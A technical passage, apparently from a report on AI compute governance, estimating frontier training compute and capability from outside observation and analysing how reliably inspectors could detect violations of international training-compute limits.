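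Comparing the squares of the two medians suggests that about two-thirds of the error in the harder case came from not knowing the compute. This estimate is close to the published 66%, but it applies only to models whose compute has to be guessed, and the two tests covered different numbers of models (312 and 123). In the running example, the 45% attributed to the share of the site has the same weakness as the published decomposition, because it follows from an assumed factor of 2.

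### Adding the step to capability

To work out how capable the model is, the observer also has to multiply by algorithmic efficiency. Researchers usually estimate its improvement by how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. If the reference methods are a year older than the training run, the observer multiplies by one year of progress.

Models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks), so no single benchmark can measure capability over many years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. On this scale, a model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and a gap of zero means an expected score of 50%.

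They then related capability to training compute:

capability = s × ln(training compute) + b

The slope s measures how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same, and b rises as methods improve. The slope estimate uses three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same increase with old methods, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

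This figure is very uncertain. One Llama family gives a rate of 5× a year (95% interval 2 to 10), another gives 4× (1 to 10), and Llama 3.1 gives 20× (7 to 50). Each estimate comes from a slope based on just four models. Ho and colleagues summarize the results as a range from 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress. They found the Llama 3.1 result suspicious but saw no good reason to exclude it.

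If the range from 1 to 50 were a 90% interval, its spread factor would be the square root of 50, or 7.1. Adding this link to the other five gives

(ln k)² = 1.06 + 3.83 = 4.89, so k = 9.1

Algorithmic efficiency would then account for 78% of the variance. A central efficiency factor of 7.1 would give an effective compute of 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 5.1 × 10^26 to 4.3 × 10^28.

But the range runs from the lowest to the highest end of three separate 95% intervals, so it isn't a 90% interval. If the observer treats it as one 95% interval, this link's spread factor at 90% is 5.2 and the total is 6.9, and this link accounts for 72% of the variance.

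Other estimates suggest that relying on the smaller number would be unwise. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and gives its author's best guess as 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates 20×, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Ho and colleagues also tried other methods, including a regression of capability on compute for all models at once and another on both compute and release date.

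| Estimate | Progress per year | Stated interval | Spread factor at 90% | Total with the other five links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, all models at once | 3.5× | 2.6 to 4.8 (95%) | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, compute and release date | 20× | 7 to 40 (95%) | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, Llama slopes | 6× | 1 to 50 (three 95% intervals) | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10× | 2 to 50 (80%) | 7.9 | 10 |
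| MIRI, overall guess | 20× | 2 to 200 (80%) | 19 | 23 |

The intervals in the top two rows are misleadingly narrow. They don't overlap, though both come from the same research project, so at least one must leave out a large source of error. That error probably arises because developers improved their methods and increased their compute at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues warn that fitting all models at once probably attributes gains from better methods to compute.

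The running example still uses the factor of 7.1 and the total of 9.1, which lie between the formal reading of the Llama range and the two overall guesses. These sources aren't independent, because Epoch AI's author contributed to some of the estimates under review and MIRI used Epoch AI's figures for training compute.

When the chain includes this link, better evidence about the data center reduces the total uncertainty very little. If the observer knew the training compute exactly, the total would fall only from 9.1 to 7.1. Halving the error in the share of the site would lower it to 8.4, while halving the error in algorithmic efficiency would lower it to 4.1.

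The choice of reference also matters because, if the rate of progress is unknown but constant, the log error grows in proportion to the time between the reference methods and the training run. The total would be 3.1 with a gap of three months, 4.1 with six months, and 57 with two years. An observer should therefore compare the run with the most recent model whose compute and test results are both public, even if the figures for an older model are slightly better.

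### What the rates measure

The figures in the table describe different kinds of progress. MIRI's post is about *catch-up* progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after some developer first reaches it. Followers know that the capability is achievable and can train on the earlier model's output, which the first developer couldn't do. Frontier progress is the extent to which better methods help leading developers reach capabilities that no model has had before. The catch-up rate is the right one for a follower's site, and the frontier rate is the right one for a leading developer's site.

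MIRI took models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of capability, drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The slope of each line gives a yearly rate of algorithmic progress. The median rate was 16×, and a weighted average was about 60×. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives rates for individual levels that range from 2× to 30,000× a year, which shows how unstable these lines are.

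A critic argued in the comments that such a spread shows the method is unreliable, and that two models known for inefficient training, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result. The author reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, and the critic withdrew the point about the two models. Other objections stand. Developers may have optimized later models more heavily for benchmarks, and later models tend to use more compute when they answer, which offsets part of the saving in training compute. Both would make progress look faster than it is. The critic still agreed that 3× a year, estimated by an earlier study of 2012 to 2023, is too low for catch-up.

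These rates are industry averages, but the observer wants to know about one developer. Epoch AI's author concedes that the earlier study assumed every company had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Much of the measured progress may also come from better training data. A developer can buy or generate such data without publishing anything, so outsiders are unlikely to notice.

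Some algorithmic improvements also help more at larger scale, so the last step of the estimate depends on the earlier ones. Epoch AI describes an experiment from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. An observer who underestimates training compute will also underestimate an efficiency factor that grows with compute in this way.

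For those two points, effective compute grows as training compute to the power 1.4. If the methods in the running example behaved the same way, the factor of 2.8 for training compute would become 4.3, and the total would rise from 9.1 to about 11. This is probably an extreme case, because the switch to transformers was an unusually large change and the experiment used more than ten orders of magnitude less compute than the example. Nobody has comparable measurements near 10^26 FLOP.

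### From a factor to points

Capability on the scale of Ho and colleagues rises with the logarithm of compute, so multiplying compute by a given factor adds a fixed number of points. If s is the slope of capability against ln compute, an error of a factor k in compute becomes an error of s × ln k points. A factor of 9.1 in effective compute therefore changes capability by about 2.2s points, which doesn't mean the model is nine times better or worse.

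The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of the same scale with more convenient numbers. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to 150. On the original scale these models score 1.81 and 2.65, assuming ECI uses the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One original unit therefore equals 20 / 0.84, or about 24 ECI points. The slope of 0.168 equals 9 ECI points for every tenfold increase in compute, or just under 3 points per doubling.

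This conversion passes a rough check. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, which converts to 13 ECI points. Epoch AI gives 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared.

In the running example, the factor of 2.8 in training compute becomes an error of about 4 points either way. The error would be 3 points with the lowest slope among the Llama families and 5 with the highest. Converting the factor of 9.1 in the same way overstates the error, giving 9 points.

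Ho and colleagues calculated the yearly rate by dividing the yearly gain in capability at fixed compute by the slope and taking the exponential. Much of the range from 1 to 50 therefore reflects disagreement about the slope, which largely cancels when the observer multiplies by the slope. The Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families imply rates of 4× and 20× a year, a fivefold difference, but the corresponding gains in capability are 0.26 and 0.40 units, or 6 and 10 ECI points.

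It is better to convert each part to points first and combine them afterwards. Ho and colleagues put the yearly gain at fixed compute between 0.1 and 0.5 units, which is 7 ECI points with an error of about 5 either way. Treating this as a 90% interval, as with the range from 1 to 50, and combining it with the 4 points from training compute gives

√(4.8² + 4.1²) = 6.3 points

Algorithmic progress accounts for 57% of this variance, compared with 78% when the result is effective compute. So an observer who only needs a capability estimate is somewhat better off than the factor of 9.1 suggests.

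An error of 6.3 points either way is still substantial. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so the error equals more than five months of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the research group METR, so 6.3 points would be a factor of about 2.4 in task length. Scores on a single benchmark can change even faster. Epoch AI reports that a version of GPT-5 with an ECI of 138.8 solved 8% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, while another with an ECI of 142.0 solved 19%.

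The index adds a smaller uncertainty of its own. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90% interval of 140.9 to 143.7, and OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with an interval of 145.3 to 148.5. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a score of 154.0 and a wider interval, 151.5 to 158.4. An additional error of 1.5 points would raise the 6.3 to only 6.5. All three intervals predate a revised method that uses a Bayesian model, which Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry published on November 4, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. One stated aim of the revision is to better justify the uncertainty estimates, so the older widths may no longer hold.

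Intervals of this kind don't account for the possibility that a single number is the wrong way to summarize capability. Claude models do better on a programming benchmark than their overall score predicts, and worse on a test of recognizing places from images. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialized model can get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field, which is a problem if the worry is about one dangerous skill. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tried six models on its own work tasks, including the two at the top of the index, and none met the standard it applies to employees.

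### A better model from less compute

When an efficiency factor is unknown, compute estimates can rank two models' capabilities in the wrong order, as OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 show. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI says that GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute, although the exact numbers are uncertain. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the scale of Ho and colleagues and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference of about 13 ECI points.

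Epoch AI attributes this to a change in *post-training*, the stage that follows initial training on large amounts of text. Until recently, post-training used about a hundredth as much compute as initial training. New techniques for training models to reason made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that they let a developer use roughly a tenth of the compute for initial training without losing performance. In its illustration, $20 million of initial training plus $2 million of post-training achieves what previously took $200 million plus $2 million. OpenAI apparently chose to apply the new techniques to a smaller model because applying them at the scale of GPT-4.5 would have required too much time and experimentation.

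With the slope of 0.168, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 28 times its training compute to match GPT-5, which came out only about half a year later. Steady progress at a yearly factor between 1 and 50 would produce a factor between 1 and 7 in half a year. Progress therefore seems to come partly in jumps, so choosing a recent reference model helps less than the calculation for a six-month gap suggests.

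Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, and performed about as well. The errors in the running example would make such results fairly common. Suppose an observer knows that one developer used exactly three times as much training compute as another, but the efficiency of each is uncertain by an independent factor of 7.1. The developer with less training compute would have the higher effective compute in about a quarter of cases. With a tenfold difference in training compute, this would happen about 9% of the time.

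An observer at the data centers might not have seen less activity for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI compared only the final training runs, and it thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. It also expected the next generation to use more training compute again, once OpenAI had learned to apply the new techniques at a larger scale.

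## How far do cross-checks and access narrow the interval?

The estimate of 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP for the running example has a spread factor of 2.8. The observer can reduce this spread either by finding another estimate of the same quantity or by getting access to the building and its records.

### Combining two estimates

Suppose a leaked document gives the size of the model and the amount of training data. From these the observer calculates 9 × 10^26 FLOP, with a spread factor of 3. The usual way to combine the two estimates is to average their logarithms, with weights inversely proportional to their variances. If the errors are independent, the spread factor of the result follows from

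**1 / (ln k)² = 1 / (ln k₁)² + 1 / (ln k₂)²**

For 2.8 and 3, the right-hand side is 1/1.06 + 1/1.21 = 1.77, so (ln k)² is 0.56 and k is 2.1. The first estimate gets a weight of 53% and the second 47%, so the combined estimate is 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 3.6 × 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27.

The gain is smaller if the errors have a common cause, for example because the same insider supplied both the size of the model and the length of the run. With a for ln k₁ and b for ln k₂, the formula for a correlation of ρ is

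(ln k)² = (1 − ρ²) × a² × b² / (a² + b² − 2ρab)

At a correlation of 0.5, the combined spread factor is 2.5, so the second estimate narrows the interval less than half as much as an independent one would.

Adding more sources of the same kind doesn't remove the error they share. As with totals over many sites, combining n equally uncertain estimates multiplies the logarithm of the spread factor by √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), where ρ is the correlation between each pair of errors. Ten independent estimates, each with a spread factor of 3, combine to a factor of 1.4. The combined factor is 2.3 if the correlation is 0.5 and 2.9 if it is 0.9. Even an unlimited number of sources with a correlation of 0.5 is only as good as two independent ones.

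Separate news reports often rely on the same measurement. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* concerns a satellite analysis by Epoch AI, and 3DTested (2026) has an article with the same headline. Someone who found both articles and Epoch AI's original post would still have only one measurement.

### Six sources on Stargate Abilene

For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources on total facility power. Some were direct reports of the site's capacity, and others came from Epoch AI's own cooling and chip models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. That is well below 163 MW, the geometric mean of the two ends of the range, so the analysts evidently trusted some sources more than others.

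The highest value is 1.37 times the lowest. Six independent estimates, each with the cooling model's spread factor of 1.54, would typically differ more, with the highest nearly twice the lowest. These sources may have been more accurate than a typical cooling estimate, or they may have shared errors, which would move all the values together without widening their range. For example, Crusoe, which developed the site, published both the site's power capacity and its number of chips in one report, so a "direct" power figure and a chip-based estimate could both depend on that report and share its errors.

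Even in the best case, this kind of cross-check would only slightly narrow the estimate of training compute in the running example. Six independent estimates would reduce the spread factor for IT power from 1.54 to 1.19, but the factor for training compute would fall only from 2.8 to 2.6, because the share of the site, the largest source of error, would be as uncertain as before.

Two sources can also appear to agree when they measure different things. At Colossus 1, the older of SpaceXAI's sites in Memphis, cooling-based estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes this as in line with the published capacity of 300 MW. But the local utility's announcement shows that 300 MW was the power xAI had requested from the grid, and the site also had gas turbines. Epoch AI's *Colossus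 1* (2026) now gives 340 MW for the computing equipment alone. The 300 MW figure was useful evidence, but not an independent estimate of the whole site's capacity.

### The Colossus 2 claim

The combined interval has the same width whether or not the two estimates agree. If the leaked document had implied 9 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 9 × 10^26, the formula would still have given a spread factor of 2.1. An observer therefore has to compare the estimates before averaging them. Independent estimates with spread factors of 2.8 and 3 should lie within a factor of 4.5 of each other 90% of the time. A much larger gap suggests one estimate is wrong or the two describe different things.

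On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the site was running but probably wouldn't reach 1 GW until May. According to 3DTested, it had only about 350 MW of cooling capacity. Epoch AI said this wasn't enough to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, "even in winter conditions". That many chips would need about 1,150 MW at 2,090 W of IT power for each GB200, and 350 MW would support fewer than 170,000.

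The claim was 2.9 times the cooling estimate of 350 MW. With a spread factor of 1.54, that gap is four standard deviations, which would occur about once in 30,000 cases under a normal distribution. Product specifications suggest an error of at most a factor of 2, which would raise the estimate only to 700 MW.

Musk's figure could also have referred to the power of the whole facility. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says facility power is typically 1.3 times IT power, so a 1 GW facility would have about 770 MW for computing. That is still 2.2 times the cooling estimate and three standard deviations away. The gap would disappear only if the figure covered both Memphis sites. Epoch AI's current estimates are 239 MW of IT power for Colossus 2 in January and 340 MW for Colossus 1 in June. Together they correspond to about 750 MW of facility power. Musk's figure is a third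 higher, which is well within the method's range of error, but his post named only Colossus 2.

SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, later published figures that support Epoch AI. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated May 20 and quoted by Epoch AI, lists a second cluster at Colossus 2 with 110,000 GB300 processors and 220 MW. The first cluster has the same number of chips. At least 220,000 more chips belonged to the "next phase of expansion". Four months after the announcement, the filing therefore listed 220,000 chips, or 40% of the 550,000. Adding the other computing equipment gives 490 MW of IT power, or roughly 640 MW for the facility.

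Epoch AI's timeline has the site at that level on April 6 and at 946 MW of IT power on June 15. If those dates are right, facility power passed 1 GW between them, which fits the January forecast of May. Epoch AI had earlier forecast February. The filing confirms the sizes of the first two clusters, but the dates still depend mainly on Epoch AI's reading of the images. In September, Musk put the site at 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, or 550,000 in total, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Climbs Premarket As Musk Teases 3 Nvidia Chip Waves*.

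Averaging 1,000 and 350 MW in January would have been a mistake, because their geometric mean, about 590 MW, is more than twice Epoch AI's present figure for that month. The rule for combining estimates assumes that errors are as likely to be high as low, which is often untrue of company announcements. The Federation of American Scientists describes another case, a data center that Khazna was building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a satellite image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been only nearing completion in August.

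### Chip supply as a ceiling

A site can't contain more chips than its owner has obtained, so sales records provide an upper limit that doesn't depend on interpreting satellite images.

In the running example, the errors in power and compute per watt give the site a 90% interval of about 110,000 to 360,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose we know from sales records that the owner has no more than 250,000 in total. Discarding every possibility above that limit leaves an interval of 105,000 to 240,000. The upper end falls by a third, while the lower end hardly moves. In practice the limit would be less sharp, because estimates of chip sales also have errors.

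Worldwide, the upper bound is much looser. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask whether all the chips that an international AI agreement needs to control could be found. Using Epoch AI's data, they count 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million belong to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. Epoch AI had located the facilities housing only about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total. That figure is older than Epoch AI's estimate that its database covers 46% of computing capacity.

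Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s in one place, used as in the running example, could deliver 6.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, ten times the example's central estimate. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a hidden run of the example's size.

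Untraced chips affect a national estimate more when the observer has attributed fewer chips to that country. Adding a million to China's 1.12 million attributed chips would nearly double the total, and adding all 3.36 million untraced chips would quadruple it. These are limits rather than likely values, since the untraced chips are surely not all in one country. For a country with ten million traced chips, a missing million would add only 10%.

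Knowing who owns the chips doesn't establish which country they are in either, because companies can install them abroad. Searching for the buildings also has limits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal facilities above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, as long as nobody is trying to hide them. That conclusion rests on a single study. Even a 10 MW site could deliver 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is above the European threshold.

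### Estimated and disclosed GPU-hours

Researchers can also compare estimates with what developers disclosed. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) did this for GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. They calculated the minimum GPU-hours for each model by dividing its training compute, as recorded in Epoch AI's database, by the peak speed of the chip it was trained on. Then they divided that minimum by the disclosed GPU-hours. The result should be the chips' utilization, which can't exceed 100%.

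Both figures existed for 119 models. Morand and colleagues set aside 19 of them (16%) as anomalies because the ratio was above 100% or below 10%. Many were fine-tuned models, whose compute figure included the original model's training but whose disclosed hours covered only the fine-tuning. In other cases, Epoch AI had calculated the compute with a different peak speed for the same chip. For the remaining 100 models, a straight line on the logarithmic scale explained 98% of the variance and corresponded to a nearly constant utilization of about 27%.

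This is weaker support for compute estimates than it seems. The models differ so much in size that a line can explain 98% of the variance and still miss individual models by a lot. For example, if their GPU-hours had a log standard deviation of 3, the unexplained 2% would correspond to a spread factor of about 2. Excluding ratios below 10% and above 100% also ensures that no remaining model is more than a factor of 3.7 from the typical 27%.

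The two sides of the comparison aren't always independent, either. The anomalies with mismatched chip speeds arose because Epoch AI had calculated some compute figures from the chips and training time. For such a model, the ratio is just the utilization that Epoch AI assumed, often 30%.

The exercise does show how often records cover different things. An outside observer could easily make the same mistake by attributing a fine-tuning run's chips and dates to the training of the whole model. The sample also leaves out the most secretive developers, since only 131 of the 897 models in the database had both a training time and a chip count.

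When a model's GPU-hours are not disclosed, assuming 20% utilization instead of 27% raises the estimated hours by 35%, and assuming 35% lowers them by 23%. When Morand and colleagues tried 20% and 35%, their averages changed by only 10% to 17%, because they had disclosed hours for more than half of the models.

### What access buys

Access narrows the interval most when it replaces the most uncertain links in the estimate. The table shows how the spread factor for training compute in the running example depends on what an inspector can see. The rows with power meters assume that metered energy can be converted into FLOP to within a factor of 1.3.

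| Access | Links still uncertain | Spread factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | all five | 2.8 |
| List of the chips at the site | share, utilization, duration | 2.3 |
| Power meter for the whole site | energy conversion, share, duration | 2.3 |
| List of chips, plus records of which ones the run used and when | utilization | 1.3 |
| Power meters on the run's own chips throughout | energy conversion | 1.3 |

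The accuracy of 1.3 comes from a small experiment in 2026. A researcher ran 88 artificial training workloads on two of Nvidia's V100 chips and tried to infer the number of operations without looking at the code. The researcher calibrated the estimator on two-thirds of the workloads and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 200 random splits. A simple formula that used only power readings had a median error of 12.9%. A small neural network that also used each workload's duration and data-traffic readings reduced this to 10.4%.

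A median error of 10.4% means that half of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.104 of the true value. If the errors are log-normal, the 90% spread factor is 1.27. When the researcher designed workloads to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25%.

This result may not carry over to a data center. All 88 workloads trained the same general type of model with 16-bit numbers, and the researcher included only workloads that used the chips heavily most of the time. The estimator was also calibrated on similar workloads whose true totals were known. An inspector would need comparable calibration data for newer chips and other number formats, and might have to get it from the developer under inspection. At a large site, the readings could also include cooling, storage and machines waiting for repairs.

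The estimator's errors varied from one workload to another. All the chips in a large training run run the same workload, so having 100,000 chips instead of two wouldn't average the error away.

The relationship between power and computation doesn't seem specific to the V100, since Newkirk and colleagues' model of H100 servers had a similar error, though it works in the opposite direction. But that model also covered individual servers rather than a whole data center.

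In the table, an inspector with complete and honest records does as well as one with meters, because the spread factor for utilization is only 1.29 to begin with. Meters are mainly valuable when the inspector doesn't trust the records. If meters had a spread factor of 1.7 in a real data center, they would still be much better than the outside estimate. Combining the meter reading and the outside estimate as independent estimates would give a spread factor of 1.6, with 79% of the weight on the meters.

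If the meters did achieve a factor of 1.3, the outside estimate would get only 6% of the weight in the combined estimate. It could still reveal computing that the meters missed, but only a large amount. By chance alone, the metered total would fall below the outside estimate by a factor of 2.9 or more in 5% of cases, so an inspector couldn't treat a twofold shortfall as evidence of missing chips.

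## When does an estimate show that a limit was broken?

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the same number as the Californian threshold. The observer's estimate for the running example is 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so a violation looks likely. To say how likely, the observer needs the log standard deviation σ, which is 0.626 for a spread factor of 2.8:

**probability that the true value exceeds the limit = Φ( ln(estimate / limit) / σ )**

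Here Φ(x) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre. For this limit, ln 6.6 / 0.626 is 3.0, so the probability that the limit was broken is Φ(3.0), or 99.9%. If the limit were 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same estimate would be about a third above it, but the probability would be only 67%.

The formula assumes a *flat prior*, which means that before making the estimate, the observer considered all values equally plausible on the logarithmic scale. For example, a true value between 10^25 and 10^26 was as likely as one between 10^26 and 10^27. An observer with good reason to believe that most developers obey the limit should assign a lower probability to a violation than the formula gives.

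The formula also assumes that a training run took place. The chips in a large building may be used only to answer customers' questions. If the observer thinks there is a 20% chance of that, the probability of a violation can't be above 80%, however large the site is.

### The undecided band

An observer who wants to be 95% sure before drawing a conclusion can use the spread factor k without the formula, because the true value has a 5% chance of lying beyond each end of a 90% interval. The estimate shows a violation if it is above the limit times k, and compliance if it is below the limit divided by k. The range between these two values is the *undecided band*. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a spread factor of 2.8, it runs from 3.6 × 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

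The band narrows if a verifier accepts less confidence. Baker and colleagues mention that 90% might be sufficient. At 90%, the band would run from 4.5 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26, so its top would still be about five times its bottom.

The confidence needed from verification depends on how much harm a violation could do. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. By contrast, states spent decades solving the problem of verification before agreeing to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

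### The smallest violation an observer can reliably catch

A government negotiating a limit wants to know how far a rival could exceed it before an outside observer would probably notice. Unlike inferring the true value from an estimate, this calculation needs no prior, because it starts from the true value and predicts what estimates would result.

Suppose the observer raises an alarm only when the estimate is above the limit times k. A party exactly at the limit then has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. To have a 95% chance of detection, a violator must use so much compute that even an estimate that is too low by a factor of k still reaches the alarm level. This adds a second factor of k:

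**smallest violation detected 95% of the time = limit × k²**

In the running example, k² is about 8. The chance of an alarm rises slowly up to that point:

| True training compute | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| At the limit | 5% |
| 2 times the limit | 30% |
| 2.8 times the limit | 50% |
| 5 times the limit | 82% |
| 7.8 times the limit | 95% |

A small chance of detection may still deter cheating. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, borrows from cryptography the idea of a *covert adversary*, a cheater who wants to avoid being caught. Such a cheater holds back if the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught is greater than the expected gain. With a 30% chance of detection, the loss has to be at least 3.4 times the gain.

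The draft proposes a system that checks random samples of a data center's work. The system has to catch a cheater only once, so repeating the checks makes detection more likely. Repeating an outside estimate helps much less, because an observer who misjudges the chips in a building this month will probably misjudge them next month too.

Negotiators can also set the legal limit below the level they consider dangerous. If that level is 10^27 FLOP, dividing it by k² gives a limit of 1.3 × 10^26. The observer would then detect a dangerous run 95% of the time, but the agreement would also ban many runs that nobody considers dangerous. Baker and colleagues propose a buffer for a different reason. They would set the threshold for each check at half the overall threshold, because a cheater might combine undeclared computing at a known data center with computing at a hidden one. That factor of two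 would help against splitting, but it is far too small to cover an eightfold gap.

### What the limit restricts

The limit could instead apply to effective compute or to an earlier quantity in the chain, such as IT power. It could also apply to *installed compute*, the combined peak speed of the chips at a site, which depends only on IT power and compute per watt.

| Limit on | Spread factor (k) | Undecided band, as multiples of the limit | Violation detected 95% of the time (k²) |
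|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1.5 | 0.65 to 1.5 | 2.4 times the limit |
| Installed compute | 1.8 | 0.55 to 1.8 | 3.3 times the limit |
| Training compute | 2.8 | 0.36 to 2.8 | 8 times the limit |
| Effective compute | 9.1 | 0.11 to 9.1 | 83 times the limit |

An outside observer can check a limit on IT power fairly well, but power is the weakest indicator of how capable a model is. A power limit also becomes looser as hardware becomes more efficient. If compute per watt keeps rising by a factor of 1.34 a year, the same power will support 2.4 times as much computing after three years. A limit on effective compute comes closest to what regulators care about, but an outside observer might be unable to show that a developer had exceeded it, even many times over.

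These factors can also be expressed as months of growth in training compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that training compute for the most advanced models has doubled about every six months over the past decade, or 4× a year, citing data from 2022 and 2023. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2.8 in 9 months and 9.1 in 19 months. If we assume that growth is now 5× a year, the same increases take about 8 and 16 months.

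The second figure in each pair includes only growth in training compute. If training compute grows by 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency by 7.1× (the central rate in the running example), effective compute grows 9.1× in about 7 months. The wide band for effective compute therefore looks less extreme in time than in FLOP.

### Showing that a site could not have exceeded a limit

To show that a site exceeded a limit, an observer needs minimum values for the share of the site used for a run, the chips' utilization and the run's duration. These minimums are hard to defend, and the only certain minimum for the share is zero. Maximum values are much easier to defend, because a run can't use more than the whole site, exceed the chips' peak speed or start before the site opened.

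Suppose the site in the example opened 150 days ago. If one training run has used the whole site since then at 50% utilization, the estimate is 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Only IT power and compute per watt remain uncertain, with a combined spread factor of 1.8, so the observer can be 95% sure that the site delivered less than 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Even at 100% utilization, which no training run reaches, that bound would be 9.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The observer can therefore conclude, without knowing what happened inside, that the site didn't break a limit of 10^28 FLOP.

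This argument is reliable but not very sensitive. At 50% utilization, it can show that a site did not exceed 10^26 FLOP in 150 days only if the central estimate of the site's IT power is below about 4 MW. For a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the estimate must be below about 43 MW.

If the operator cooperates, it can lower the maximum by showing what the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data center can verify enough of its work to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Harack and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a general problem in verification, that a party can easily prove it has something but has trouble proving it doesn't. Because computing power is finite, every confirmed legitimate use leaves less for a secret one.

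Harack and colleagues ask how worried a verifier should be if a perfect system covered 80% of a party's hardware. In the running example, the other 20% could deliver 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 50% utilization. That is below a limit of 10^27 FLOP but more than three times a limit of 10^26. To be 95% sure that the site had stayed below 10^26 FLOP, an observer who had only estimated its size would need a credible account of 97% of its capacity, while an inspector who had counted the chips would need 94%.

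An owner with several sites can also use more compute than the upper bound for any one of them. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to become able to spread a large training run over many distant data centers. They give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites, and argue that a state could easily accept a 30% higher cost to hide a violation. The run in the running example is the same size, so each site would have 5,000 H100s and perform 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. With a limit of 10^26 and a spread factor of 2.8, each site would fall just below the undecided band. An observer who judged the sites one at a time would clear all 20, although together they had used 6.6 times the limit.

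### How often an alarm is right

The reliability of an alarm depends on how common cheating is, as well as on the test's error rates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 parties cheat, and the test detects 95% of cheaters but also flags 5% of honest parties. The observer would catch about 48 cheaters and raise false alarms for about 48 of the 950 honest parties, so only half the alarms would be correct.

That example puts every honest party exactly at the limit and every cheater at about eight times the limit. If the honest parties stayed at half the limit, the false-alarm rate would drop to 0.3% and 94% of alarms would be correct. If the honest parties stayed at the limit and the cheaters went to only twice the limit, 24% of alarms would be correct. The observer therefore needs to know how close to the limit honest parties usually come before accusing anyone.

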